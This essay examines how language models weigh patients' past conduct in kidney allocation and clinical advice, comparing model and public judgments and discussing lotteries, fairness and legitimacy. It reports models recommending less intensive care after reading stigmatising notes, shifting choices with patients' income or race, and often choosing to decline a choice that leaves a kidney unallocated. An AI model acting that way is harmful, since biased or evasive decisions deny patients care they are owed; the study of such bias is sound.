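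To guide an algorithm properly, a survey would have to start with patients who have equal prospects, as Chan and colleagues did, and then vary how much longer the drinker would live, so that people had to say how much benefit they would give up to favour the other patient. Chan and colleagues suggest testing this trade-off between responsibility and benefit. The survey would also have to offer a lottery as an option, explain what is known about control over drinking, and ask the same people again later. Until researchers do this, the existing surveys can show which patient most people would choose in a tie, but not how much weight an algorithm should give to responsibility.

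## What language models do with a patient's past choices

Language models answer the question about A and B very differently from the public. Hosseini and colleagues ran both of Chan and colleagues' kidney experiments on 12 models from five companies. Seven of the models can run with or without *reasoning*, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those seven were tested both ways, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration went through every case ten times, starting a new conversation each time, as if it were ten participants.

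In the first experiment, the hospital had already chosen A over B because of B's habit. The models judged B much as people did, especially when they used reasoning.

| B's responsibility for (1 to 5) | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney disease | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

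In the second experiment, people and models chose who should get the kidney. B had now given up the habit and had the same prospects as A. About 68 percent of people gave the kidney to A, but the models did so only 9.4 percent of the time with reasoning and 24.7 percent without it. They mostly chose "decide randomly", so B's habit usually didn't serve even as a tiebreaker. Their average agreement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues call this pattern the *judgment-consequence gap*, in which the models rate a patient as responsible but this doesn't affect who is treated.

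Most configurations chose A even less often than these averages suggest. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and accounts for about 9 of the 24.7 percentage points among the 11 configurations that ran without reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini accounts for nearly 6 of the 9.4 points among the eight that used reasoning. That model came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of its answers, while only 3 percent of people did.

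The gap is also smaller than it sounds. In half the cases in the first experiment, B carried on with the habit. When B stopped, as B always did in the second experiment, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for missing out was 2.92, just below the neutral 3. They rated B even less at *fault* for missing out, averaging 2.9 out of 7, while people averaged 4.8. So they rated B responsible for the drinking but mostly not for going without a kidney, which is consistent with a lottery. Someone can be held responsible for a choice and still be treated equally, as when a society pays for a burned firefighter's care.

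### What B knew and what B was told

The models' answers depended heavily on whether B could have known the risk.

| | People, B knew | People, B had no easy way to know | Models, B knew | Models, B had no easy way to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to A | 71% | 62% | 24% | 8% |
| Rated B at fault for missing out (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 4.57 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

For models without reasoning, the rate of choosing A fell by about two-thirds. The paper's main text gives the fall as 37.4 to 12.6 percent, but its appendix gives it as 30.6 to 10.3 percent.

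Both people's and models' answers shifted with B's knowledge, but the models' fault ratings fell about four times as far. Hosseini and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they conclude that only models take B's knowledge into account.

The design may have exaggerated the difference. Each person in the original experiment read about only one level of knowledge, while each model received all the levels in a single conversation, which makes the contrast obvious. However, when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the models' ratings of responsibility still dropped sharply if B couldn't have known.

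The drop in the models' rating of B's responsibility for *the habit itself*, from 6.38 to 3.87 out of 7, is hard to defend. Not knowing that alcohol damages kidneys is a good reason to hold B less responsible for kidney failure, but B's choice to drink was just as free either way. People separated the drinking from the disease better than the models did on this question, and their average rating varied by only 0.03 points.

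Hosseini and colleagues also added three cases in which B had been falsely told, by an unnamed third party, by another person or by an AI agent, that the habit didn't create a risk of kidney failure. The models treated B almost exactly as they did when B had no way to know about the risk, and the source of the false information changed their average ratings by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

We can't compare this with people's judgments because the original participants didn't see these cases. The cases also don't specify whether B had good reason to trust the advice. A patient who asked a doctor and got a wrong answer seems less responsible than one who ignored the doctor and believed a stranger. Varying the reason for B's belief could show whether models excuse every mistaken patient or only those with good reason for their belief.

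### Longer reasoning and other illnesses

In the seven models that allow reasoning to be turned on or off, turning it on raised the average rating of B's responsibility by 0.36 points for the disease and 0.56 for missing out on the kidney. But it also made the models choose a lottery slightly more often, 88 percent of the time instead of 81.5. Hosseini and colleagues infer that deeper reasoning widens the gap between the models' judgments of responsibility and their choices.

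The evidence for this is limited because two models produced most of the change in allocation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of choosing A fell from 33 to 2 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 59 to 46 percent. The other five models chose A at most 5 percent of the time in either mode, so their rates could not fall much. The safer conclusion is that reasoning brought the models closer to people in how they judged B but not in how they allocated the kidney.

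The researchers then swapped the kidney for an expensive lung cancer drug or a hip replacement, using smoking as the habit each time. The models chose the non-smoker in 16 percent of the kidney cases, 12 percent of the lung cases and 23 percent of the hip cases. These differences weren't statistically significant.

But two models answered differently for the hip replacement. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose a lottery for the kidney and the cancer drug, but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the non-smoker 33 percent of the time for the kidney and 73 percent of the time for the hip.

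Smoking hadn't caused the hip disease in these cases, and the models correctly gave B very little responsibility for it, an average of 1.75 out of 5. But the cases mentioned that smoking makes infections and slow healing more likely after surgery. So these two models penalised the smoker more when smoking had caused less of the illness but was a clearer threat to recovery. We would expect this if they were responding to prognosis rather than blame, though two models are a small sample.

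### Older models preferred lighter drinkers

A year earlier, a team with some of the same members got nearly the opposite result. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked eight older models to choose between pairs of patients who differed in age, number of dependants and how much they drank before diagnosis (zero, one or two drinks a day). When drinking was the only difference, the models generally chose the lighter drinker, as most people did. When the models could flip a coin instead, they rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip most often, but still much less often than people did.

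Dickerson and colleagues also tested these models on the eight imaginary patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the light drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. They would therefore give a kidney to a 70-year-old light drinker with skin cancer in remission ahead of an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. Based on the human survey's scores, about 81 percent of people would choose the 30-year-old. Two DeepSeek models instead always chose the younger patient.

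Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two studies to their different cases. Patients in the earlier study differed in ways that people commonly treat as relevant to allocation, while their own patients differed only in a past habit whose medical effects they had made equal. In the earlier study, a model could take "two drinks a day" as a sign that the patient would do worse. One or two drinks a day is a weak sign, but even a weak sign can decide between two patients if nothing else separates them.

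This explanation is plausible, and the hip replacement results fit it. But the two studies also used mostly different models, and the later one included questions about responsibility and fairness as well as about who should get the kidney. Any of these differences could have contributed.

Researchers could find out by giving the same models several versions of one case:

| Version of the case | Choice if only prognosis counts | Choice if past drinking also counts |
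|---|---|---|
| B drank, and the case doesn't mention prospects | A | A |
| B drank, and both would gain ten years | Lottery | A |
| The other patient never drank but would gain 8.5 years to A's ten | A | A |
| B drank but would gain 10.5 years to A's ten | B | A, unless the discount is very small |

The second row matters most. If the explanation is right, the older models should switch to a lottery when told that the patients would do equally well, and the newer ones should start to favour A when that sentence is removed. The last row measures the size of any discount, which neither study did, by raising B's gain in steps until the model switches to B. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, so it would be a good model to start with.

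### Why the models chose a lottery

Hosseini and colleagues think the newer models' answers reflect a stable commitment to treating patients equally. Their best evidence is the reasoning behind 450 answers from five configurations. In 279 of these answers, the model rated B highly responsible and still chose a lottery. The reasoning in 97 percent of those 279 acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to something like fairness or equal treatment. Some of DeepSeek's reasoning considered whether B deserved lower priority and then rejected the idea. The two larger models in this test chose a lottery in 98 percent of their answers, compared with 72 percent for the three smaller ones, so choosing lotteries doesn't look like a failure to understand the case.

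This shows that the models connected the two questions, but it is weaker evidence about what caused their choice. The researchers sorted the reasoning mainly by searching for keywords, and it would be hard to justify a lottery without using words about fairness. OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' hidden reasoning, so for the two GPT models the researchers used the explanations written alongside the answers. Models can also give reasons that had little to do with how they reached an answer.

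The cause may be training. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters probably mark down answers that seem discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues accept that this may contribute but doubt that it explains everything, because the models call it unfair to use B's habit and don't change their choices when they reason for longer. But a model that learned from training to avoid discriminatory choices might also have learned to describe them as unfair and to write reasoning that supports a lottery.

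Medical ethics may also have shaped the models' answers. A lottery is close to what the American Medical Association's code requires for A and B, and the models' training text probably includes this code and many discussions of it. If so, the models may be repeating the profession's official view, while the people in Chan and colleagues' experiment were giving their own. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving models the same choice in a non-medical setting, such as a mountain rescue in which the team can save only one of two climbers.

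A less flattering possibility is that some models simply avoid choosing between patients. The researchers reworded the third option for five of the models:

| Wording of the third option | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79% |
| Leave it to chance | 78% |
| Flip a coin | 74% |
| Decline to choose | 59% |

The drop in the last row suggests that the models preferred equal chances for the patients over no answer. Yet they declined to choose in most cases, even though that gives nobody the kidney. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the third option every time, whatever its wording, so we can't tell whether they favor equal chances or avoid deciding.

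The format of the questions also accounted for a good part of the near-unanimity. The main prompt listed the question about who should get the kidney together with the statement that using B's habit would be unfair. Each conversation also ran through many similar cases, so a model could match its earlier answers. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of lotteries fell from 83 to 64 percent, and the shares for A and for B both rose. A lottery was still the most common answer.

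A general preference for equality doesn't explain the results well either, at least for older models. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to pick from several unequal ways of dividing goods among three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick the least unequal division, but Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

Those divisions also leave out the distinction that matters most to luck egalitarians, between losses that result from people's choices and losses that don't. To test whether a model draws it, researchers could tell the model that one person has less because they lost a bet and another because someone stole from them, then ask it to share out some extra money. A luck egalitarian model would compensate the theft victim first. A model that divided the money only to reduce inequality would treat the two alike, as would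 one that had learned never to hold people's conduct against them.

### Training a model to choose as people do

Developers can change these patterns with fairly little extra training. Dickerson and colleagues *fine-tuned* four small and medium-sized models, which means they trained already trained models further on a narrow set of examples. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. The researchers trained the models on 30 of each person's answers, 3,960 in all, and tested how well they predicted the other ten.

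| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B, choosing one of two patients | 58% correct | 77% correct |
| Qwen 3 14B, with a coin flip allowed | 45% correct | 66% correct |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing one of two patients | 56% correct | 72% correct |
| Gemma 3 27B, with a coin flip allowed | 41% correct | 56% correct |

People disagree about these cases, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same case could never score 100 percent. Even so, the best result wasn't impressive for a language model. A decision tree, a simple program that works like a flowchart, got 78 percent right without a coin flip and 64 percent with one.

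Fine-tuning also made the models choose lighter drinkers significantly more often, bringing them closer to the human answers. A developer could probably use the same method to make a newer model favour A. But the people in this dataset saw only the patients' age, drinking and dependants. A model trained on their answers would therefore mix blame with expected benefit, as Freedman and colleagues' scores do, unless the patients in each training case had equal prognoses.

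The models learned much less about when to be undecided. Before fine-tuning, none of them flipped a coin. Afterwards they flipped roughly as often as people did, but over 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. A hospital that wanted lotteries only for close cases couldn't rely on a model trained this way to recognise them.

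### Blame in the medical notes

In all these kidney experiments, the researchers explicitly asked the model to choose between patients. A model that helps a doctor will more often read one patient's notes and suggest what to do next. Blame can affect that suggestion even if no one mentions fairness.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine recent models on invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, fibromyalgia or cirrhosis, the scarring of the liver that heavy drinking can cause. They wrote a neutral version of each set of notes, then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with ones that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient, leaving test results and other clinical facts unchanged. For instance, in the neutral notes they described a patient as unable to take his medicine consistently because he had difficulty getting to the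 pharmacy. In the blaming version, they called him "intermittently noncompliant" and put his "trouble" getting there in quotation marks.

All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed their decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. For cirrhosis, the least intensive option was to remind the patient to follow medical advice. The most intensive was to admit him to hospital to remove excess fluid and also refer him for a transplant assessment. A patient with stigmatising notes could therefore miss the assessment, and a hospital would never compare him with other patients. The scoring can't show how often this happened, because a referral alone and a hospital admission alone both received 50 points.

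This isn't quite a responsibility discount, because the researchers changed the wording of the notes and not the patient's conduct, and some of the wording expressed doubt about symptoms rather than blame. A model might also read "noncompliant" as a prediction that the patient won't take his medicine. But the neutral notes already said that he often missed it, so the harsher version added only a doctor's opinion of him.

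*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) found that models people might use as therapists showed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. Most showed at least as much towards alcohol dependence as towards depression. The study measured attitudes, not who gets treatment. Together with the results on medical notes, though, it suggests that a model's preference for a lottery is poor evidence that it will treat drinkers equally in ordinary tasks.

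Making the models reason for longer only partly reduced the effect of the stigmatising notes. Huang and colleagues also had the models rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding, which worked less well. The models seem to have been bad at spotting the wording that influenced them.

### From test cases to real patients

The kidney cases are deliberately artificial. They describe two patients who are identical except for one habit, with no names, jobs or families. Real patient records contain much more detail, and irrelevant details can change a model's answers. *Socio-Demographic Bias*, which tested nine models on 100 health dilemmas, provides some evidence of this.

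*Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* reports the test in full. When the test added details such as a patient's income, race or gender, every model changed some of its choices. For example, the models chose the option with the best overall results 17 percent of the time when the case mentioned billionaires, but under 7 percent when it mentioned a Black transgender woman. So a model that recommends a lottery for A and B might not recommend one if A were a teacher and B were homeless.

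A model's answer may also depend on whether it is deciding whom to help or whom to harm. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) asked nine models whom to rescue from the sea and whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed. The models' preferences were fairly consistent in the rescue cases and more varied in the harmful ones. The people differed in traits such as age, race and looks, not in how they had behaved. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that would allocate a kidney by lottery would also use one to decide between hitting a jaywalker and hitting a pedestrian crossing legally. A good test would also vary why the jaywalker was in the road.

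Models also differ from doctors in how uniform their answers are. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 doctors 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of the doctors chose the same option. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times they were asked in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent when the doctors were more divided.

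If doctors disagree about whether drinking should count against a patient, B's chances depend on which doctor B sees, whereas a single model used by every hospital would give B the same decision everywhere. Llama 4 Scout would almost always choose A, while Claude Opus 4.7 would nearly always choose a lottery. Turning reasoning on or off could also change the outcome, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A about a third of the time with reasoning off and almost never with it on.

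*AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from the Toronto hospital network UHN, describes a system in which several copies of a language model act as members of a liver transplant committee, including a surgeon, a liver specialist and a social worker. The researchers tested it on real data from about 8,400 transplant candidates from 2004 to 2023. It correctly identified 98 percent of the patients who shouldn't receive a transplant. It also predicted whether a transplant would help patients survive, with 92 percent accuracy for six months and 95 percent for a year.

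The system's task was to predict survival, so it wasn't told to consider fault. But the data on survival after a transplant come only from patients whom human committees accepted, often under the six-month rule. High accuracy therefore can't show whether the system would be fair to the drinkers the committees turned away. To check, researchers could give it pairs of records that have the same expected survival and differ only in past drinking, and see whether its recommendations change.

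The results for A and B will also need updating. The 12 models in Hosseini and colleagues' study had all come out by May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. The larger models chose lotteries more often than the smaller ones, so their successors might do the same. But models from only a year or two earlier had favoured lighter drinkers, and we won't know how much of the difference between the two sets of results came from the models and how much from the questions until someone runs both sets of cases on the same models.

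## What an AI system should do when it decides or advises

Most of the newer language models would draw lots between A and B, while most people would give A the kidney. Neither fact settles what a system *should* do. A developer has at least five rules to choose from:

| Rule | A and B would each gain ten years | A would gain ten years, B twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore past conduct | Waiting time or a coin toss | B |
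| Follow the hospital's published policy | Under the AMA's code, something like a coin toss | Under the AMA's code, B, unless two years is too small a difference to count |
| Copy majority opinion | A | Unknown, because the surveys didn't ask |
| Count B's years at 0.9 | A | B |
| Hold a lottery weighted by years gained, with B's counted at 0.9 | A 53%, B 47% | A 48%, B 52% |

An equal lottery would give B a 50 percent chance in both columns.

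A system that ignores past conduct doesn't require an estimate of how much control B had, and it can't penalise patients for telling their doctors the truth. That is a strong practical argument for ignoring conduct, since the earlier invented figures gave only a 48 percent chance that B was responsible. But A can reasonably complain that B probably wouldn't be competing for this kidney without having drunk heavily, so A faces a 50 percent risk of not getting it partly because of how B lived. The complaint is weaker on a real waiting list, where A would probably have had some other rival.

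Following the hospital's policy leaves the decision to people who have the authority to make it and whom patients can challenge. Institutions also have long experience of rationing. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, points out that institutions often put the sickest transplant patients first even when treating healthier ones earlier might do more good overall. One reason is that people don't want to feel that society could abandon them. A developer who started from a textbook formula could easily miss this concern.

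Policies can be wrong, though, as the six-month rule was for patients who couldn't survive the wait. They can also be too vague to decide a case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how to apply them. For example, "treat patients according to need" doesn't help when two patients have the same need. With a language model, the people who rate its training answers may end up deciding how a principle applies. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these raters to judges and argues that they have too much unscrutinised discretion. If most of them preferred answers that favoured A, the model could learn a responsibility discount that no hospital had adopted.

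Copying the majority may help a public hospital keep the trust of the people who pay for it. But if 71 percent of people would choose A over B, a system that copies the majority will choose A every time, even though 29 percent disagreed. Public judgment can also go badly wrong. Das gives the example of the Seattle committee that decided who got dialysis in the 1960s. It relied heavily on patients' supposed social worth, especially their economic status.

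*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes an alternative to copying people's answers case by case. People would choose principles for AI without knowing what position they would hold, as in John Rawls's thought experiment. This prevents them from favouring themselves, but it might not settle the case of A and B. If you were equally likely to be either patient, you would have a 50 percent chance of getting the kidney under every rule in the first column. You would have to choose on other grounds, such as whether you wanted hospitals to investigate your past.

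A tie-break or small discount favours the blameless patient with little or no loss in years of life. The objection, as before, is that a slight difference in responsibility can still determine who lives.

### Claims and lotteries

Lotteries avoid that problem, and the best-known argument for them comes from the philosopher John Broome. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply it to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. On Broome's account, a person has a *claim* to a good if fairness requires that they get it. If A's claim to a kidney is slightly stronger than B's, B still has a claim, and a hospital that compares only benefits overlooks it. Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and since a kidney can't be divided, the hospital should divide the chances of getting it.

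Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. People with stronger claims must have a greater chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the strengths of the claims, a simple lottery that meets both conditions is:

Chance that person i is chosen = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

If B's claim is 0.9 times as strong as A's, B's chance is again 47 percent. A tie-break fails the second condition because it gives B no chance. An equal lottery fails the first if drinking weakens B's claim. Broome's theory doesn't settle whether drinking weakens it, so people who disagree about that can still agree that B should have some chance.

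Fairness in this sense can't be the only thing that matters. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that an allocation is perfectly fair if everyone with an equal claim gets the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be fair to A and B. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

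Critics object that lotteries waste relevant information. Jain and colleagues compare a patient with a 51 percent chance of surviving to one with a 49 percent chance. They also report the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that it would be very unfair if a patient with a much weaker claim won, which they illustrate with a 99 percent chance against a 1 percent chance. The table adds a middle case and assumes that whoever misses out dies.

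| Chances of survival with the kidney | Survivors per 100 kidneys if the better prospect always wins | Survivors with a weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51 | 50 |
| 75% and 25% | 75 | 62.5 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 98 |

In Hooker's case, the weaker patient almost never wins, so a weighted lottery loses about one life per 100 kidneys, the same as in the near-tie. It loses the most lives when one patient has a clear advantage but the other still wins fairly often. So waste is a good reason not to use a weighted lottery for every choice, but a poor reason to avoid one when patients are nearly equal.

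Jain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people with the strongest claims are chosen automatically and a lottery decides among those near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records, assuming that job support should go to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When their models chose the top quarter of people, about 63 percent of those chosen did stay unemployed that long. Allocating half the places by lottery lowered that share by only about 0.8 percentage points.

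The lottery sacrificed little, partly because the predictions were poor. About 44 percent of the people in the data stayed unemployed for a year, so the models weren't much better than chance at telling people near the cut-off apart. A lottery would lose more years of life where doctors could predict survival well. Between A and B it would lose none, because they have the same prospects. The only information it could waste is B's past, so the objection that a lottery wastes information works only for people who already think B's drinking should count.

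### What changes when a machine decides

A single model used everywhere would remove the differences between doctors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It also warns that a model's errors can be duplicated across conversations.

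This matters most when several decisions affect the same person. Suppose five kidneys become available before B dies, and B ties with a different blameless patient for each one.

| Rule used every time | Chance that B misses all five |
|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 3% |
| Lottery with B's ticket at 0.9 | 4% |
| Lottery with B's ticket at 0.5 | 13% |
| Tie-break against drinkers | 100% |

A rule that looks mild in a single case can shut the same people out everywhere if many institutions use it. Jain and colleagues call this *systemic exclusion*. Their example is hiring, where more than 60 percent of the hundred largest American companies use the same vendor. Hospitals that bought the same ranking software could have the same problem. In simulations where a quarter of people succeeded each time, giving up about 2 percent of the expected benefit reduced the share who were rejected everywhere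 by more than a fifth.

Jain and colleagues argue against treating doctors' existing inconsistency as a kind of lottery, because nothing makes it follow the strength of people's claims, and prejudice often concentrates the bad results on the same groups. If doctors are more lenient towards drinkers who remind them of themselves, a low-income drinker may lose out nearly as often as under a fixed rule.

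Machines may also leave less room for mercy. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* warns that blind attachment to principles can distance people from the circumstances of a case. A doctor who learns that B began drinking after the death of a child might relent, but a program with no place to record this can't. If A and B need the same kidney, though, the doctor's mercy to B leaves A without it. The lack of discretion is therefore a more serious fault when a rule denies B a kidney that nobody else needs.

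A donated kidney remains usable for only a day or two, which leaves little time for appeals. B could challenge the hospital's rule or correct an error in the records beforehand, but would have little hope of reversing a decision once surgeons had operated on A. A hospital that takes conduct into account should therefore show patients, when they join the list, what it has recorded about them.

### Who has the authority to choose the rule

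A developer may have no better right than a doctor to decide how much B's drinking should count against B. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, report the objection that it may be paternalistic for a state to enforce a controversial view of what people deserve. Philosophers, doctors and the public disagree about drinkers, so giving drinkers' interests less weight is controversial.

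In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come from fair processes, which they think can be justified publicly to people with different values. In their view, following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough, because these standards give too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglect the need to justify the system to everyone it affects. B, for example, may never use the hospital's software but could die because of it.

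Suppose a citizens' assembly that includes drinkers and transplant patients hears from addiction specialists and votes for a tie-break. If the process was fair, their view seems to imply that the hospital's system should follow the result. Someone who thinks the tie-break insults B would still think the assembly was wrong. So a fair process can give a rule authority that a developer's private opinion can't, but it doesn't make the rule right.

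The usual ways of training models don't provide this authority. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude that crowdsourced judgments, training on people's ratings, and training on a written list of principles all fail to give a controversial moral output enough justification or political legitimacy. This counts equally against a model that learned to prefer A and one that learned to draw lots.

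Asking a model what the people affected, such as drinkers, would object to is a poor substitute for asking them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that simulations by language models still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

### Doubt about the principle itself

Anthropic wants its models to aim for calibrated uncertainty about ethics and to treat handling that uncertainty well as itself an ethical challenge. One way to handle the uncertainty is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the estimated probability that each moral view is right by how much is at stake according to that view, then adding up the results.

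Suppose a hospital's designers think there is a 40 percent chance that responsibility should reduce a patient's claim at all. If it should, the years of a patient who is responsible for their condition count 25 percent less. B is 48 percent likely to be responsible, so B's expected discount is 0.40 × 0.48 × 25 percent, or 4.8 percent.

| What the designers believe | Expected discount | Years B must gain to match A's ten |
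|---|---|---|
| The discount is right and B is responsible | 25% | 13.3 |
| The discount is right, but B may not be responsible | 12% | 11.4 |
| B is responsible, but the discount may be wrong | 10% | 11.1 |
| Both are in doubt | 4.8% | 10.5 |

If B would gain twelve years, designers certain about both B's history and moral theory would choose A, but these doubts would lead them to choose B instead. The effects of the two doubts multiply, so even moderate doubt about each shrinks the discount considerably.

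However, it still leaves a tie-break. If both patients would gain ten years, B's count as 9.52, so A always wins. The earlier calculation favoured a lottery because it counted denying a blameless B an equal chance as a serious wrong, whereas this one counts only years of life.

A coin toss produces 9.76 discounted years on average, 0.24 fewer than always choosing A. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that ranking B by past conduct wrongs B as badly as losing one year of life would. The expected loss from that wrong is 0.3 years, which makes the coin toss slightly better. If the wrong is only as bad as losing half a year, the expected loss is 0.15 years and A should get the kidney.

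The method assumes that people can put a probability on a moral view, and the designers' 40 percent could as easily have been 20. It also assumes that different views measure value on the same scale, so that a luck egalitarian's discounted year can be compared with an insult to B. Leaving out a view can bias the result. If there were a 10 percent chance that B's hard childhood should raise B's claim by half, this would add 5 percent and cancel the discount. Some people reject this approach and would act on whichever view is most likely to be right. Here that would mean ignoring B's drinking, since the designers think it is 60 percent likely that responsibility shouldn't count.

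So a hospital can't use the calculation to set an exact weight. It is more useful as a check on designers who find the luck egalitarian argument fairly convincing and are tempted to program the full discount.

### An algorithm that ranks patients

Kuppler and colleagues recommend separating prediction from decision. Predicting how long B would live with the kidney is a medical task, but deciding how to use that prediction requires a view about justice. If programmers combine the two in a single score, B can't tell whether a low score is due to a poor prognosis or a penalty. If they keep them separate, doctors and researchers can check the prediction against what happens to patients, and the public can debate how it should be used.

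For the second part, a hospital's software should follow a published policy from a body with the authority to set one. If that policy doesn't mention past conduct, the software should ignore past conduct, because nobody has authorised giving a patient's interests less weight on that basis. A lottery is a reasonable way to settle ties, including near-ties where the difference between patients is smaller than the error in the predictions. If the model's estimates are typically wrong by two years, a six-month gap between A and B gives very little reason to favour either. The hospital should record each draw so that B can check it and staff can't keep redrawing until the patient they prefer wins.

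OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, supports this kind of openness. It says people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question unfairness.

### An adviser to a clinician

A doctor who sees only that patient A scored 87 and patient B scored 79 may accept the ranking without realising that it includes a judgment about drinking. An AI adviser should state the medical comparison first and then identify any value judgment that would change the order. For A and B, it could report that both would gain ten years, that preferring A would mean counting B's past drinking against B, and that the AMA's code rules this out.

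When the patients' prospects differ, the adviser can show how large a discount would reverse the ranking. If A would gain ten years and B twelve, B ranks first unless the doctor discounts B's years by more than about 17 percent. The doctor then has to decide whether the hospital's policy could justify a discount that large. This is better than choosing a weight without telling the doctor, or refusing to help, which would leave the doctor to make the same judgment less carefully.

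The adviser's summary of the notes would still influence the doctor. If it repeated "noncompliant" without mentioning that B couldn't get to the pharmacy, an explicit statement about values would do little good. The summary should report what B did and what is known about why.

### A chatbot whose user took a foolish risk

Suppose a hiker ignores a sign closing a mountain path, gets lost at dusk and asks a chatbot for help. The hiker may be far more responsible for the danger than B was for kidney failure. But helping the hiker doesn't take help away from anyone else, so the triage argument gives the chatbot no reason to help less.

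Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should likewise respect people's right to make risky choices within their own lives and avoid lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deployed it has instructed otherwise. So an insurer could restrict Claude to questions about policies, but couldn't make it withhold an emergency number from a customer whose life was at risk after drinking.

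The hiker's conduct can still affect what help the chatbot gives. If the path is closed because of falling rocks, the chatbot should find out which path the hiker took and warn them not to go back the same way. This information matters because it can help prevent further harm. If a reckless driver asks for help after a crash, the chatbot should also ask whether anyone else is hurt. The driver's liability might matter if the driver and another injured person later needed the same ventilator, but it doesn't justify giving the driver worse first aid.

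The conversation gets harder if B asks, "Did I do this to myself?" Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. It doesn't want Claude to say falsely that nothing could have been done, but Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A chatbot could likewise tell B that heavy drinking probably contributed, that nobody can be certain in one patient's case, and that causing an illness is different from deserving to go untreated. If B then asks who should get the kidney, the chatbot can explain the main arguments and the hospital's rules.

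If a clinic also lets a chatbot hand out scarce appointments, giving one patient the last appointment of the day means another has to wait. The clinic therefore needs a published rule for allocating appointments, as it would for any other system that ranks patients.
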